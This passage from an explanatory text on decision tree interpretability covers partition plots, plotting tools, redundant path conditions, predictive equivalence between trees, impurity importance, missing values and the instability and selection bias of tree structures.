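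This happens because a tree tests only the features needed to sort the training cases. *Build a classification decision tree*, from a course by the French research institute Inria, gives an extreme example. Its penguin tree makes a single split, at a bill depth of 16.45 mm, and is given an impossible penguin with a bill 15 mm deep and 0 mm long. The tree never tests bill length, so it still assigns the penguin to the group below the threshold, where Gentoo is the most common species.

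The reader cannot see this from the class shares in the setosa leaf or from the interval calculated earlier for its error rate. At best, both describe flowers like those in the leaf, not flowers with short, wide petals.

Parttree has an option to end the rectangles at the smallest and largest measurements in the data. This would not remove the colour from the upper left corner of the iris plot, because a length of 1.5 cm and a width of 2 cm are both ordinary, although no flower in the data has both. A better method is to draw the smallest box that contains the training cases in each rectangle and grey out the rest of the rectangle. For the versicolor leaf, this box runs from 3.0 to 5.8 cm in length and from 1.0 to 1.7 cm in width. There may be gaps even inside the box, so the individual points should stay visible.

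### Slanted boundaries and staircases

A partition plot shows the staircase a tree uses to approximate a slanted boundary, and the size of the resulting error is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both range from 0 to 1, and a case belongs to class A when x₂ is greater than x₁ and to class B otherwise. The true boundary is the diagonal x₂ = x₁ of the unit square. A tree can divide the square into n columns of equal width and cut each column with one horizontal line, predicting A above the line and B below it. The best height for each cut is the height of the diagonal at the middle of the column.

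In each column, the horizontal line and the diagonal then enclose two small triangles, one on either side of the middle. Both sides next to the right angle have length 1/(2n), so each triangle has area 1/(8n²). The tree is wrong inside the triangles and right everywhere else. With two triangles in each of n columns, the total error is

2n × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n)

Each column needs two leaves, so n steps take 2n leaves.

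| Steps | Leaves | Share of the square with the wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16 | 3.1% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |

Doubling the number of leaves only halves the error. A tree with four steps can have a depth of 3, but reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves.

The total area of the triangles equals the error rate only if cases are spread evenly over the square. Two features worth comparing are often correlated, and the cases then cluster around the diagonal, where the triangles are. With four steps, all the errors lie within 0.125 of the diagonal, measured vertically. If all cases were spread evenly within that band, which covers 23.4% of the square, the error rate would be 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%.

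The corners of such a staircase come from the form of the model. With four steps, the prediction changes at x₁ = 0.25 for some values of x₂, but nothing special happens in the data there. With three steps, the corners would be elsewhere. A regular staircase therefore suggests a slanted or curved boundary. One way to check is to add x₂ − x₁ as a feature. If the boundary is the diagonal, a single split at 0 on this feature replaces the staircase.

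Another remedy is to use oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several features, for example whether 0.4 × length + width is above 3.5. On a plot of two features, each oblique split is a slanted line, and the leaves are polygons. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* plots both kinds of split on a reduced Titanic dataset, with horizontal and vertical cuts in one plot and slanted cuts in the other.

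Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, measured how much smaller these trees can be. Their program, OC1, used 13.0 leaves on average to tell faint stars from galaxies, with 95.0% accuracy. When they restricted it to ordinary splits, it averaged 29.3 leaves and reached 94.0%. On the irises, the two versions produced trees of almost the same size, 3.1 and 3.2 leaves. Slanted lines make little difference there, which is one reason the irises are a tidy teaching example.

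Oblique splits are harder to find than ordinary ones. According to Murthy and colleagues, n cases with d features allow n × d ordinary splits but up to 2^d × C(n, d) oblique ones, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d cases out of n. For 150 irises and two features, that is 300 ordinary splits and up to 44,700 oblique ones. Oblique splits are also harder to read. The star and galaxy data have 14 features, and nobody can draw a boundary that depends on all of them.

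Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, note that a split can still be drawn if it uses at most two features. *Bivariate Decision Trees* argues for allowing two features per split because the much smaller trees make up for the more complicated tests. Upadhya and Cohen also propose splits that send several separate ranges of one feature to the same branch. On a toy dataset with two features, an ordinary tree needed six splits and theirs needed two. However, the reader has to study a small curve at each node instead of a single threshold, so the effort of reading the tree falls by less than the number of nodes does.

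### Plots of numerical predictions

For a regression tree, each rectangle gets a colour from a continuous scale, such as light for low predictions and dark for high ones. The colour is constant inside a rectangle and jumps at its edge. Almost every leaf edge is a decision boundary, because two leaves rarely have exactly the same mean, and the size of the jump matters more than its presence.

The data points need the same colour scale as the rectangles. Predictions are averages, so they cover a narrower range than the outcomes. In the earlier example, the outcomes 2, 4, 10 and 12 fall in two leaves with means of 3 and 11. If the program scales the rectangles' colours from 3 to 11 and the points' colours from 2 to 12, the lowest colour means 3 for a rectangle but 2 for a point. McDermott warns of this mismatch in *Visualise simple decision tree partitions*, an earlier manual for the package,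 and sets the limits of the fill scale to the range of the data. On a shared scale, the more a point's colour differs from its rectangle's, the larger the prediction error.

In a partition plot, an interaction between the two features appears in the colours of the rectangles. For example, a two-by-two grid might have predictions of 2 and 6 in the bottom row and 5 and 9 in the top row. Moving up adds 3 on both sides, so the features don't interact. If the top right value were 15 instead of 9, moving up would add 3 on the left and 9 on the right. The lines are in the same place in both cases, and only the colours differ. Predictions are much easier to compare as numbers printed inside the rectangles than as shades.

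A partition plot can also show the prediction as height. *Visualizing tree-based regressors*, a guide to dtreeviz, does this for a tree that predicts the fuel economy of cars. The plot looks like flat terraces. It shows the size of each jump in the prediction well, but a high terrace can hide a lower one behind it, so the reader may need to rotate the plot.

### Trees with three or more features

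A tree that tests three features divides a three-dimensional space into boxes. A flat plot can show only a slice through the boxes, with the third feature fixed at one value. To draw the slice, the program follows only the branch that matches the fixed value at each split on that feature. It treats the other splits as before.

Milborrow's Titanic tree tests sex, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. With sex fixed at female, a plot of age against siblings or spouses has a single colour, "survived". With sex fixed at male, the plot has a small "survived" rectangle for boys under 9.5 with fewer than three siblings aboard, and the rest is "died". Readers need both plots to see the complete rule. Someone who saw only the first would conclude that age and siblings or spouses never affect the prediction, and the second doesn't show that the tree predicts survival for all 466 women and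 girls.

A common shortcut is to fix every feature not on the axes at its average, but this can produce a case that doesn't exist. If the Titanic data code male as 1 and female as 0, the average value is 0.64. A split at 0.5 sends that value to the male branch, so the plot shows the rule for males even though its label suggests a typical passenger.

Each slice should show only the cases that belong to it. If all 1,309 passengers appear on the slice for males, most of the 339 females who survived look like errors on a "died" background, although the tree classified them correctly. The axes should also stay the same from slice to slice. In Parr and Grover's tree diagrams, every node that tests a given feature uses the same range so that readers can compare the nodes.

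Changing the fixed value of a numerical feature changes the slice only when the value crosses one of the tree's thresholds on that feature. A feature with m thresholds therefore needs at most m + 1 slices, one for each interval the thresholds create. With several fixed features, these counts multiply, so three features with two thresholds each can require up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 slices. The tree diagram is usually easier to read by then.

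A grid of plots for different pairs of features may show a separate tree in each plot rather than slices of one tree. scikit-learn's *Plot the decision surface of decision trees trained on the iris dataset* trains a new tree for each pair of the four iris features, so its six plots show six different models. None of them shows the tree trained on all four features, which appears separately as a diagram.

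### What the plotting tools draw

Some tools calculate the rectangles from the tree, and others run the model on many points and colour each point by its prediction. The method affects how exact the lines are and which models the tool accepts.

| Tool | Method | Accepts | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| partition.tree (R) | Exact lines with text labels | Trees from the R package tree with one or two continuous features | The user has to plot the data first |
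| parttree (R) | Exact coloured rectangles | rpart and partykit trees with one or two numerical features | Axes can be swapped in ggplot2 |
| dtreeviz (Python) | Regions of a tree, or boundaries of any classifier that gives probabilities | Trees from several libraries; other classifiers for boundaries | Shows at most two features at a time |
| scikit-learn display (Python) | A coloured grid of predictions | Any suitable model trained on two features | Lines are approximate |

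In the oldest and simplest approach in the table, Ripley (2019), in *Plot the Partitions of a simple Tree Model*, grows a tree on all four iris features, cuts off some of its lower splits and draws the partition over a scatter plot of petal length and width. If the tree uses only one feature, the plotting function draws a curve instead. For a classification tree, the curve shows the probability of the first class, so the reader has to know which class comes first.

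parttree's *Convert a decision tree into a data frame of partition coordinates* stops with an error if a tree has more than two features, but its code counts them in two ways. For an rpart tree, it counts the features that the tree actually tests. For a partykit tree, it counts all the features that the analyst supplied. An rpart tree grown on four features may therefore pass if its splits use only two of them, while the same tree in partykit form does not.

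The package's drawing layer for ggplot2, a popular R graphics library, infers which feature belongs on which axis. It can get this wrong and draw one feature's thresholds on the other's axis. McDermott hopes that users will normally notice, and in the penguin plot they would, because flippers are several times longer than bills. But if the features were two percentages on the same scale, a swap might not look odd. Checking one known case against the tree catches the mistake, and the option `flip = TRUE` corrects it. According to parttree's *NEWS*, this option was called `flipaxes` before version 0.1.0 (January 2025), so older scripts that use it need updating. That version also added the package's own plotting method.

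Dtreeviz can plot two chosen features of a tree trained on more than two. *Visualizing tree-based classifiers* uses it to plot petal length and width for a tree trained on all four iris features. A separate function draws decision boundaries for any classifier that gives probabilities, and Parr, Lapusan and Grover use it to mark misclassified cases. The package can now send information about a tree to a language model and print the model's explanation beside the drawing. A reader should check that explanation against the tree, since only the drawing comes directly from it.

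scikit-learn's *DecisionBoundaryDisplay* evaluates the model at 100 points along each axis by default, or 10,000 in all. This works for almost any model with two features, including black boxes, but the lines are only as precise as the grid. If incomes run from 0 to 500,000, neighbouring grid points are about 5,050 apart, and a leaf that covers a band of 2,000 can disappear from the plot. More grid points reduce the problem.

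The display also extends the axes by 1.0 beyond the data on every side, whatever units the features have. For the irises, the petal width axis therefore starts at −0.9 cm. If both features range from 0 to 1, the data occupy only the middle ninth of the plot. Setting the parameter eps to a smaller value avoids this.

With more than two classes, the display colours a tree's plot by class probability by default, using paler shades for lower probabilities. Sokol's two virginica leaves would then have different shades, and the edge between them would be visible even though the prediction is the same on both sides. To show only decision boundaries, the user has to set the response to "predict", which colours the plot by predicted class.

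## Which conditions matter and what the order of the splits means

Suppose a model predicts "yes" when at least one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is true. A tree for this rule can test x₁ at the root, predict "yes" if it is true, and test x₂ if it is false. One path to "yes" then has two conditions, "x₁ is false" and "x₂ is true". x₂ being true is enough for a "yes", and the condition on x₁ is on the path only because the tree tests that feature first. Someone who takes the whole path as the reason for the prediction may wrongly conclude that x₁ being false played a part.

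Such a condition is redundant, meaning that the rest of the path guarantees the same prediction without it. The test of x₁ must still stay in the tree, because the predictions for other cases depend on it.

### Shortening a path

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a procedure that removes redundant conditions. It handles all of a path's conditions on one feature together:

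1. Choose a feature on the path and drop its conditions, so that it may take any value.
2. Starting at the root, find every leaf that a case meeting the remaining conditions could reach. At a test of a feature that still has conditions, follow only the branches those conditions allow. At any other test, follow both branches.
3. If one of these leaves has a different prediction, restore the dropped conditions. Otherwise leave them out.
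4. Go on to the next feature, until each one has had its turn.

It is enough to try dropping each feature once. Dropping more conditions only lets more cases in, so a feature that was needed earlier is still needed later. The work for one path grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features.

One path to virginica in Sokol's larger iris tree requires a petal that is at least 2.45 cm long, narrower than 1.75 cm and at least 4.95 cm long. The third condition implies the first, and the width condition is redundant because the leaf for wider petals also predicts virginica. The rule therefore simplifies to "if the petal is at least 4.95 cm long, predict virginica". In the partition plot, dropping the width condition extends the small virginica rectangle upwards, across an edge between two leaves of the same colour.

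The smaller iris tree, with two tests, has no redundant conditions. Its virginica path needs the condition "at least 2.45 cm long", because the tree would predict setosa for a shorter petal even if it were 2 cm wide. No flower in the data has a petal that short and that wide, so the width condition alone would be enough for the 150 real flowers. The length condition still counts as necessary because the procedure covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. Izza and colleagues also give a version in formal logic that accepts rules excluding impossible combinations.

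In a published tree that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, one path to "yes" requires at most three prior offences, an age of 25 or under, no juvenile crimes and at least two prior offences. "No juvenile crimes" is redundant, because a defendant with juvenile crimes who met the other conditions would also get a "yes". A defendant given the full path as an explanation might think that their clean juvenile record had counted against them.

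The upper limit of three prior offences is also redundant, since the tree predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three. The procedure misses this because it can only drop both limits on prior offences together, and the lower limit is necessary. An analyst can find such cases by testing each limit separately. Izza and colleagues mention this kind of extension but leave it for later work.

There is another way to see which conditions a path needs. In a published tree for tic-tac-toe, five features record whether player X holds the centre and each of the four corners. One path predicts a win for X when X holds the bottom right and top right corners but not the centre, top left or bottom left. The tree has three leaves with the opposite prediction, and each conflicts with this path on certain features:

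- The first leaf conflicts only on the bottom right corner.
- The second conflicts only on the top right corner.
- The third conflicts on the top left and top right corners.

For each of these leaves, a shortened path has to keep at least one condition that rules it out. The conditions on the bottom right and top right corners together rule out all three leaves, so the other three of the five conditions are redundant.

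Some paths have several shortened versions from which no further feature can be removed. The order in which the procedure tries the features determines which version it returns. Izza and colleagues found 39 such versions of one ten-test path in a deeper tree, each using two to four features. The procedure does not always return the shortest version, and finding the shortest is computationally hard in general.

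### Why redundancy is sometimes unavoidable

A better learning algorithm cannot always prevent redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this by extending the opening example to m features, where the answer is "yes" whenever at least one feature is true, and considering any tree that classifies every input correctly.

Whichever feature the tree tests first, the answer is "yes" if that feature is true. If it is false, the same problem remains with m − 1 features, and this repeats until the last feature. The longest path to "yes" therefore has m conditions, with m − 1 features false and the last one true. That last condition alone would be enough for a "yes". Reordering the features changes which one comes last but not the length of the path, so even the smallest possible tree has this redundancy.

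With ten features, the ten paths to "yes" have 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 conditions in total, of which 45 are redundant. But the long paths may apply to few cases. If each feature is true in half of all cases, independently of the others, half the cases reach a leaf after one test and a quarter after two. The average case needs just under two tests, and only one in 1,024 reaches the "yes" leaf at the end of the longest path.

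Other rules produce no redundancy. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is true, every path needs both of its conditions, because changing either value changes the answer. Izza and colleagues show that a tree is free of redundancy only if each path is a minimal sufficient condition for its prediction. They argue that few trees learned in practice meet this requirement.

### How common redundant conditions are

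Izza and colleagues looked for redundant conditions in trees learned from 67 public datasets. One of the programs they used, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce trees that people can understand, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees had at least one redundant feature, but the share varied widely:

| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with redundancy | Possible inputs covered by those paths | Average share of redundant features on those paths |
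|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| letter | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

The number of classes probably explains part of the difference. The letter data have 26 classes, so a case that crosses a threshold will usually get a different prediction. With only two classes, many neighbouring leaves predict the same class. The fourth column counts possible inputs, not actual people or cars, which may be concentrated on other paths.

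Redundancy also appears in trees that authors chose as clear examples. Izza and colleagues examined 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each had at least one path with a redundant feature. One is the first tree in the 1984 book by Breiman and his co-authors, which sorts heart attack patients by risk. It puts patients with low blood pressure straight into the high-risk group. Of the rest, it puts younger patients in the low-risk group and separates the older ones by whether they have a fast heartbeat.

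The tree therefore classifies an older patient with a fast heartbeat as high risk whatever their blood pressure, although the path to that leaf includes a blood pressure condition. For patients with neither low blood pressure nor a fast heartbeat, age doesn't change the predicted group. Two of the tree's four paths include a redundant condition, even though the tree has only three splits.

Optimal sparse trees are found by searching over whole trees and balancing accuracy against the number of leaves. In four published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant features. Four trees are too few for a general estimate, but they show that a tree with few leaves can still have redundant features on its paths. On the monk2 dataset, 55% of the paths had redundant features in an optimal tree with nine leaves, compared with 62% in a CART tree with 16.

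### Whether redundancy makes trees hard to interpret

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means having short explanations. They acknowledge that interpretability is subjective and has no rigorous definition.

A tree with redundant conditions is still a glass-box model, because its complete rule can be read. But the evidence counts against printing a path and presenting every condition on it as a reason for the decision. Izza and colleagues warn that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation may distract a physician from the symptoms crucial to the diagnosis.

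This problem is quick to fix. Removing the redundancy from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. Izza and colleagues suggest that calling trees interpretable is justified because a program can quickly compute rigorous explanations for them. An organisation can publish the tree and give each person the shortened conditions.

One drawback of shortened rules is that they can overlap. A case with both x₁ and x₂ true meets "x₁ is true" and "x₂ is true", although it reaches only one leaf. The predictions always agree, but a rule no longer corresponds to a single leaf, so the printed class shares no longer describe the cases that meet it. In Sokol's iris tree, for example, the shortened rule for petals of at least 4.95 cm covers a leaf with 67% virginica and part of another with 98%.

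The procedure preserves only the predicted class. Someone who also uses the class shares, for example to rank applicants by risk, needs the full path. In a regression tree, where leaves rarely have the same prediction, hardly any conditions are redundant.

### Two trees with the same predictions

Redundant conditions arise because a tree has to test its features in some order, even when the rule it represents has none. For the same reason, two trees with different diagrams can be the same model. Consider the rule "x₁ and x₂", which gives a "yes" only if both features are true. Tree A tests x₁ first and tests x₂ only if x₁ is true. Tree B tests x₂ first and then x₁. The two trees give the same prediction for all four combinations of values.

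McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this relation predictive equivalence. Two trees are equivalent if they make the same prediction for every possible input, not just for the cases in a dataset. A learning program normally returns one of the equivalent trees, and the choice can be arbitrary. A list of near-optimal trees may also contain the same model several times.

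### What impurity importance measures

A common measure of how much a feature matters to a tree is impurity importance, the feature's share of the total fall in impurity produced by the tree's splits. Software reports it as a single number per feature, which depends on the order of the splits.

Suppose the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. A quarter of the cases are "yes", so the Gini impurity at the root of tree A is

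1 − (1/4)² − (3/4)² = 0.375

The split on x₁ sends half the cases to a pure "no" leaf. The other half is evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so its impurity is 0.5. The weighted average impurity therefore falls from 0.375 to 0.25, a drop of 0.125. The split on x₂ then makes the second half pure, which lowers the average by another 0.25, to zero.

| | Fall in impurity | Importance in tree A | Importance in tree B |
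|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.125 | x₁: 1/3 | x₂: 1/3 |
| Second split | 0.250 | x₂: 2/3 | x₁: 2/3 |

In tree A, x₂ is twice as important as x₁, and in tree B the reverse is true, although the two features play identical roles in the rule. In both trees the feature at the root gets the smaller share, which may seem surprising because people tend to assume that the first split is the most important.

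The imbalance grows with the number of features. For a rule that requires m features to be true, with all combinations equally common, each split lowers impurity by twice as much as the one before. The feature tested in position j therefore has an importance of

2^(j − 1) / (2^m − 1)

With ten features, the first has an importance of 1/1,023, or 0.1%, and the last has 512/1,023, or 50%. McTavish and colleagues experimented with such a rule, adding two features that had no effect on the outcome. They trained three equivalent trees on the same data with different random seeds. The importance of each useful feature varied widely between the trees, and some useful features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

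Importances can also differ between trees that make the same predictions. In the two-test iris tree, the length split lowers impurity by 0.333 and the width split by 0.260, so the importances are 56% for petal length and 44% for petal width. If the root instead tested whether the petal is narrower than 0.8 cm, each of the 150 flowers would get the same prediction as before, but width would have an importance of 100% and length would have none, because the tree would use only width.

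Measures that depend only on a model's predictions avoid the problem of order. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much accuracy falls. For "x₁ and x₂", shuffling x₁ changes the prediction only when x₂ is true and the new value of x₁ differs from the old one. This happens in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of cases, so x₁ scores 0.25 in both trees, as does x₂. Permutation importance would still differ between the two iris trees, because they are not equivalent.

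The order of the splits does matter in practice when each feature costs money to measure, as with medical tests. Suppose x₁ costs 10 to measure and x₂ costs 1, and each is true in half of all cases, independently of the other. Tree A always needs x₁ and needs x₂ half the time, so its average cost is 10 + 1/2 = 10.5. Tree B gives the same predictions but tests x₂ first, so its average cost is 1 + 10/2 = 6.

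McTavish and colleagues used this freedom to lower the cost of getting predictions from existing trees. Their program learns by trial and error which feature's value to buy next, and stops once the known values determine the prediction. They assigned each feature a random cost from 1 to 10 and tested 50 trees on each of four datasets. On all four, the program's average cost was lower than that of buying values in the order of the tree.

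### A logical form without an order

To remove the order altogether, McTavish and colleagues turn the tree into a pair of logical formulas, one for each of two classes:

1. Turn each threshold test into a yes-or-no feature, such as "age is below 26".
2. Write every path to "yes" as a list of conditions joined by "and".
3. Join these lists with "or", which gives one formula for all the "yes" predictions.
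4. Simplify the formula with the Quine–McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s, so that it has no redundant conditions and as few alternatives as possible.
5. Do the same for the paths to "no".

Both trees for "x₁ and x₂" predict "yes" if x₁ and x₂ are true and "no" if either is false. McTavish and colleagues prove that two trees have the same logical form exactly when they are predictively equivalent.

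The logical form can also show a pattern that would be hard to find by following the branches. The tic-tac-toe tree has eight leaves and tests two of the corners in two places each. Its logical form for a predicted win has five alternatives: X holds the centre, or X holds one of four pairs of corners (top left and bottom left, top left and top right, bottom right and bottom left, or bottom right and top right). The tree therefore predicts a win for X if X holds the centre or at least one corner on each diagonal.

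The shortest formula may omit some valid reasons. Suppose a tree tests x₁, then tests x₂ if x₁ is true or x₃ if x₁ is false, and predicts "yes" if the second test is true. The shortest formula for "yes" has two alternatives: x₁ and x₂ are true, or x₁ is false and x₃ is true. But x₂ and x₃ both being true is also enough, whatever the value of x₁. McTavish and colleagues therefore also use a longer version, the Blake canonical form, which lists every minimal sufficient condition. It helps most when the value of a feature such as x₁ is unknown.

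### Predictions with missing values

Following a path from the root fails as soon as a test needs a missing value. In tree A, a case with x₁ missing and x₂ false stops at the root, but tree B predicts "no" for it without needing x₁. The logical form does not depend on which tree the analyst has. It gives a prediction whenever every way of filling in the missing values would lead to the same answer.

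Analysts often fill in missing values with an estimate, such as the average of the known values. If a case's known values already determine its prediction, the estimate makes no difference. This holds even if the reason a value is missing is related to the value itself, as when people decline to report high incomes.

For "x₁ and x₂", suppose each feature has a 0.5 probability of being true and a 0.5 probability of being missing, all independently. Following tree A gives a prediction if x₁ is known and either x₁ is false or x₂ is also known, which has a probability of 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375. The logical form gives a prediction if at least one feature is known to be false (7/16) or both are known to be true (1/16), for a total probability of 0.5. It therefore gives a third more predictions from the same model and data.

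McTavish and colleagues trained CART trees of depth 3 on real data and removed values at random from the test cases. When each yes-or-no feature was missing half the time, the logical form gave 2.4 times as many predictions as path-following on COMPAS, 2.6 times as many on a breast cancer dataset, 3.4 times as many on data about shopping coupons and 3.9 times as many on wine ratings.

These figures somewhat overstate the gain because the experiment could remove "age is below 26" while leaving "age is below 40", although in practice a missing age would leave both unknown. When McTavish and colleagues removed whole features instead, the gain was smaller but still substantial. The method also cannot learn from the fact that a value is missing. If patients lack a test result because a doctor judged them healthy, a model trained on records with such gaps could use that information.

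An analyst can get the same predictions without calculating the logical form by using a simpler algorithm, which McTavish and colleagues describe in an appendix. It starts at the root and follows both branches of any split that tests a missing value. If all the leaves it reaches agree, it returns their prediction; otherwise it returns no prediction. It takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and its search is much like the one for redundant conditions.

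### A faster test for equivalence

In their September 2025 reply, *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that equivalent trees are a real problem but correct the method for finding them.

Their first correction concerns computing time. They construct trees with r pairs of features and one extra feature. When all features are true, the prediction can change only if the extra feature changes or both features of some pair change. A minimal sufficient condition for this case therefore includes the extra feature and one feature from each pair. With two choices per pair, there are 2^r such conditions. Each new pair doubles this number but adds only six nodes to the tree.

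Marques-Silva and Ignatiev ran the simplification program that McTavish and colleagues had used. It took about 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and on one with 45 nodes it had not finished after nearly 42 hours. They designed these trees to be difficult, and the method works well on the small trees in the main experiments. But McTavish and colleagues had the same problem with deeper trees on ordinary data. The calculation for the COMPAS and wine data did not finish within 12 hours, so they had to skip part of the simplification.

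The second correction is needed because a rule can have more than one shortest formula. For example, if a rule gives "yes" when three features are not all equal, one shortest formula is "x₁ but not x₂, or x₂ but not x₃, or x₃ but not x₁", and another reverses each pair. If the program returned the first formula for one tree and the second for an equivalent tree, it would wrongly report the trees as different. The opposite error cannot occur, since trees with different predictions never share a formula.

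McTavish and colleagues prevent this error by sorting the program's input and requiring it to make the same choices on every run. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree that the method is correct if both requirements are met, but doubt that anyone can formally guarantee that ordinary software will make the same choices every time. They also note that the final simplification is unnecessary for this purpose, because any two equivalent trees have the same full list of minimal sufficient conditions.

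Their own test needs no formulas. It compares each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other that has a different prediction, and checks whether any case could meet the conditions on the paths to both leaves. The trees are equivalent if and only if no such case exists for any pair. For trees with two features, this amounts to laying one partition plot over the other and looking for places where the colours differ. The test took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes.

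Trees A and B have four pairs of leaves to check. The "yes" leaf of each tree requires both features to be true, while every "no" leaf of the other requires one of them to be false. No pair overlaps, so the trees are equivalent.

The two iris trees fail the test, although they make the same prediction for all 150 flowers. Their predictions differ in the empty upper left corner of the partition plot, where the first tree predicts setosa for a petal 2 cm wide and the second predicts virginica.

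## How much of the tree is due to chance

The two iris trees that classify all 150 flowers the same way differ only at the root, where one splits on petal length at 2.45 cm and the other on petal width at 0.8 cm. Both splits isolate setosa perfectly, so they fit the data equally well, and the choice between them depends on how the software breaks ties. The R package rpart keeps whichever tied feature comes first in the data table. Scikit-learn searches the features in random order, so its choice depends on the random seed.

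### Ties and hidden features

After either root, the same 100 flowers remain, and the best way to divide them is at a petal width of 1.75 cm. If width is also at the root, the tree predicts setosa below 0.8 cm, versicolor from 0.8 to 1.75 cm and virginica above that. The runner-up for the second split, petal length at 4.75 cm, makes only one more error. Two possible roots and two possible second splits give four trees:

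| Root | Second split | Errors in 150 | Importance of petal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2.45 cm | Width 1.75 cm | 6 | 56% |
| Width 0.8 cm | Width 1.75 cm | 6 | 0% |
| Length 2.45 cm | Length 4.75 cm | 7 | 100% |
| Width 0.8 cm | Length 4.75 cm | 7 | 43% |

A feature's absence from a tree shows only that it added too little to the features the program had already chosen. The second tree omits petal length, for example, but the third uses petal length alone and does almost as well. To find out whether a feature is informative, an analyst can remove the features that compete with it and refit the tree. Without petal length the best three-leaf tree still makes six errors, and without petal width it makes seven, so each measurement can substitute for the other.

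The first two trees disagree in the lower right corner of the partition plot as well as the upper left. The first tree classifies a petal 5 cm long and 0.5 cm wide as versicolor, while the second classifies it as setosa. Together the two corners make up 39% of the plot, which covers the measured range of both features. No flower lies in either corner, so the data cannot show which tree is correct in those regions.

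### How small changes in the data change the tree

Exact ties are rare outside teaching examples, but near-ties are common, and a few cases can decide them. At the second iris split, petal width at 1.75 cm scores 39.0 on rpart's impurity measure and petal length at 4.75 cm scores 37.4, so rpart uses width. Two versicolor flowers have petals 4.9 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. Without these two flowers, width scores 38.0 and length 39.6, so rpart uses length instead. The new tree classifies nine of the original 150 flowers differently. The old tree was right about five of them, and the new tree is right about the other four.

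A change at the root usually has larger effects than a change lower in the tree. A low split affects only the cases that reach it, but a new root divides all the cases differently, so every split below it is chosen from different groups and may use a different feature. The irises are unusual because both roots produce the same two groups.

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, show the effect on hospital data. They wanted to predict whether the tumour would return in 930 patients with sarcoma, using 17 features per patient. They grew one CART tree on a random half of the data and another on all of it, limiting the depth to 4 and choosing the settings by cross-validation. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two, so a doctor used to working with the first would have found most of it gone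 after the update.

To measure how far apart two trees are, Bertsimas and Digalakis treat each tree as a set of paths. For numerical features, the distance between paths p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ (|u_p − u_q| + |l_p − l_q|) / (2 × range) + λ × (1 if the predicted classes differ, otherwise 0)

The sum runs over the features, u and l are the upper and lower limits each path sets on a feature, and λ is the weight given to a different prediction. A program then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance, and adds a penalty for any unpaired path. The two sarcoma trees were 11.2% of the largest possible distance apart. Moving a tree's thresholds at random by an average of 50% gives about 12.5%, so 11.2% is a larger difference than it may seem. The measure covers only structure, so it does not show how many patients would have received a different prediction.

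The sarcoma pair is only one example, and the larger sample may well have justified a different tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis also tested a way to get more stable trees on six medical datasets. They grew many trees on resampled versions of part of the data and many more on resampled versions of all of it, then picked from the second collection the tree closest on average to the first. This tree's average distance was 38% lower than that of the most accurate tree in the second collection, but its AUC was 0.76 instead of 0.80. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The true drop may be smaller, because they picked the most accurate tree by its score on held-out data, which tends to overstate that tree's accuracy.

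Instability harms the interpretation of a tree more than its predictions. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a text for physicists, notes that with a large enough training sample, the different trees perform equally well, even though their structures may differ drastically. With small samples, their performance can also vary a great deal.

### Why features with many thresholds win by chance

Near-ties are more of a problem for readers because CART's search is biased toward features with more possible splits. Each possible split is another chance at a lucky score. If each had a 5% chance of scoring well by accident, a feature with seven independent splits would have a 30% chance of at least one lucky score, compared with 5% for a feature with one split. Splits on the same feature overlap, so the real advantage is smaller, but features with more splits still have one.

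Some features give a program far more splits to try than others. A feature with k unordered categories, such as blood group or home region, has 2^(k−1) − 1 possible splits, because the program can divide the categories into any two non-empty groups. That is one split for two categories, seven for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty.

Loh and Shih (1997), in *Split Selection Methods for Classification Trees*, warned readers to interpret such trees with caution for this reason. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested the effect on data in which no feature predicted the outcome. They generated 120 cases with a random yes-or-no outcome, one numerical feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and repeated this 1,000 times. An unbiased program would have picked each feature equally often, but the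 rpart trees strongly favoured the features with more possible splits.

Missing values create a related bias. Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, reviews simulations by Kim and Loh in which features with more missing values won more often, although they offered fewer thresholds. She traces this to small samples. If a feature is irrelevant, the true fall in impurity from any split on it is zero, but the fall measured in a sample has an expected value of

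G / n

where G is the true impurity of the node and n is the number of cases in which the feature's value is known. With two equally common classes, G is 0.5. An irrelevant feature known for 100 cases therefore appears to lower impurity by 0.005 on average for a fixed split, and one known for only 20 cases by 0.025.

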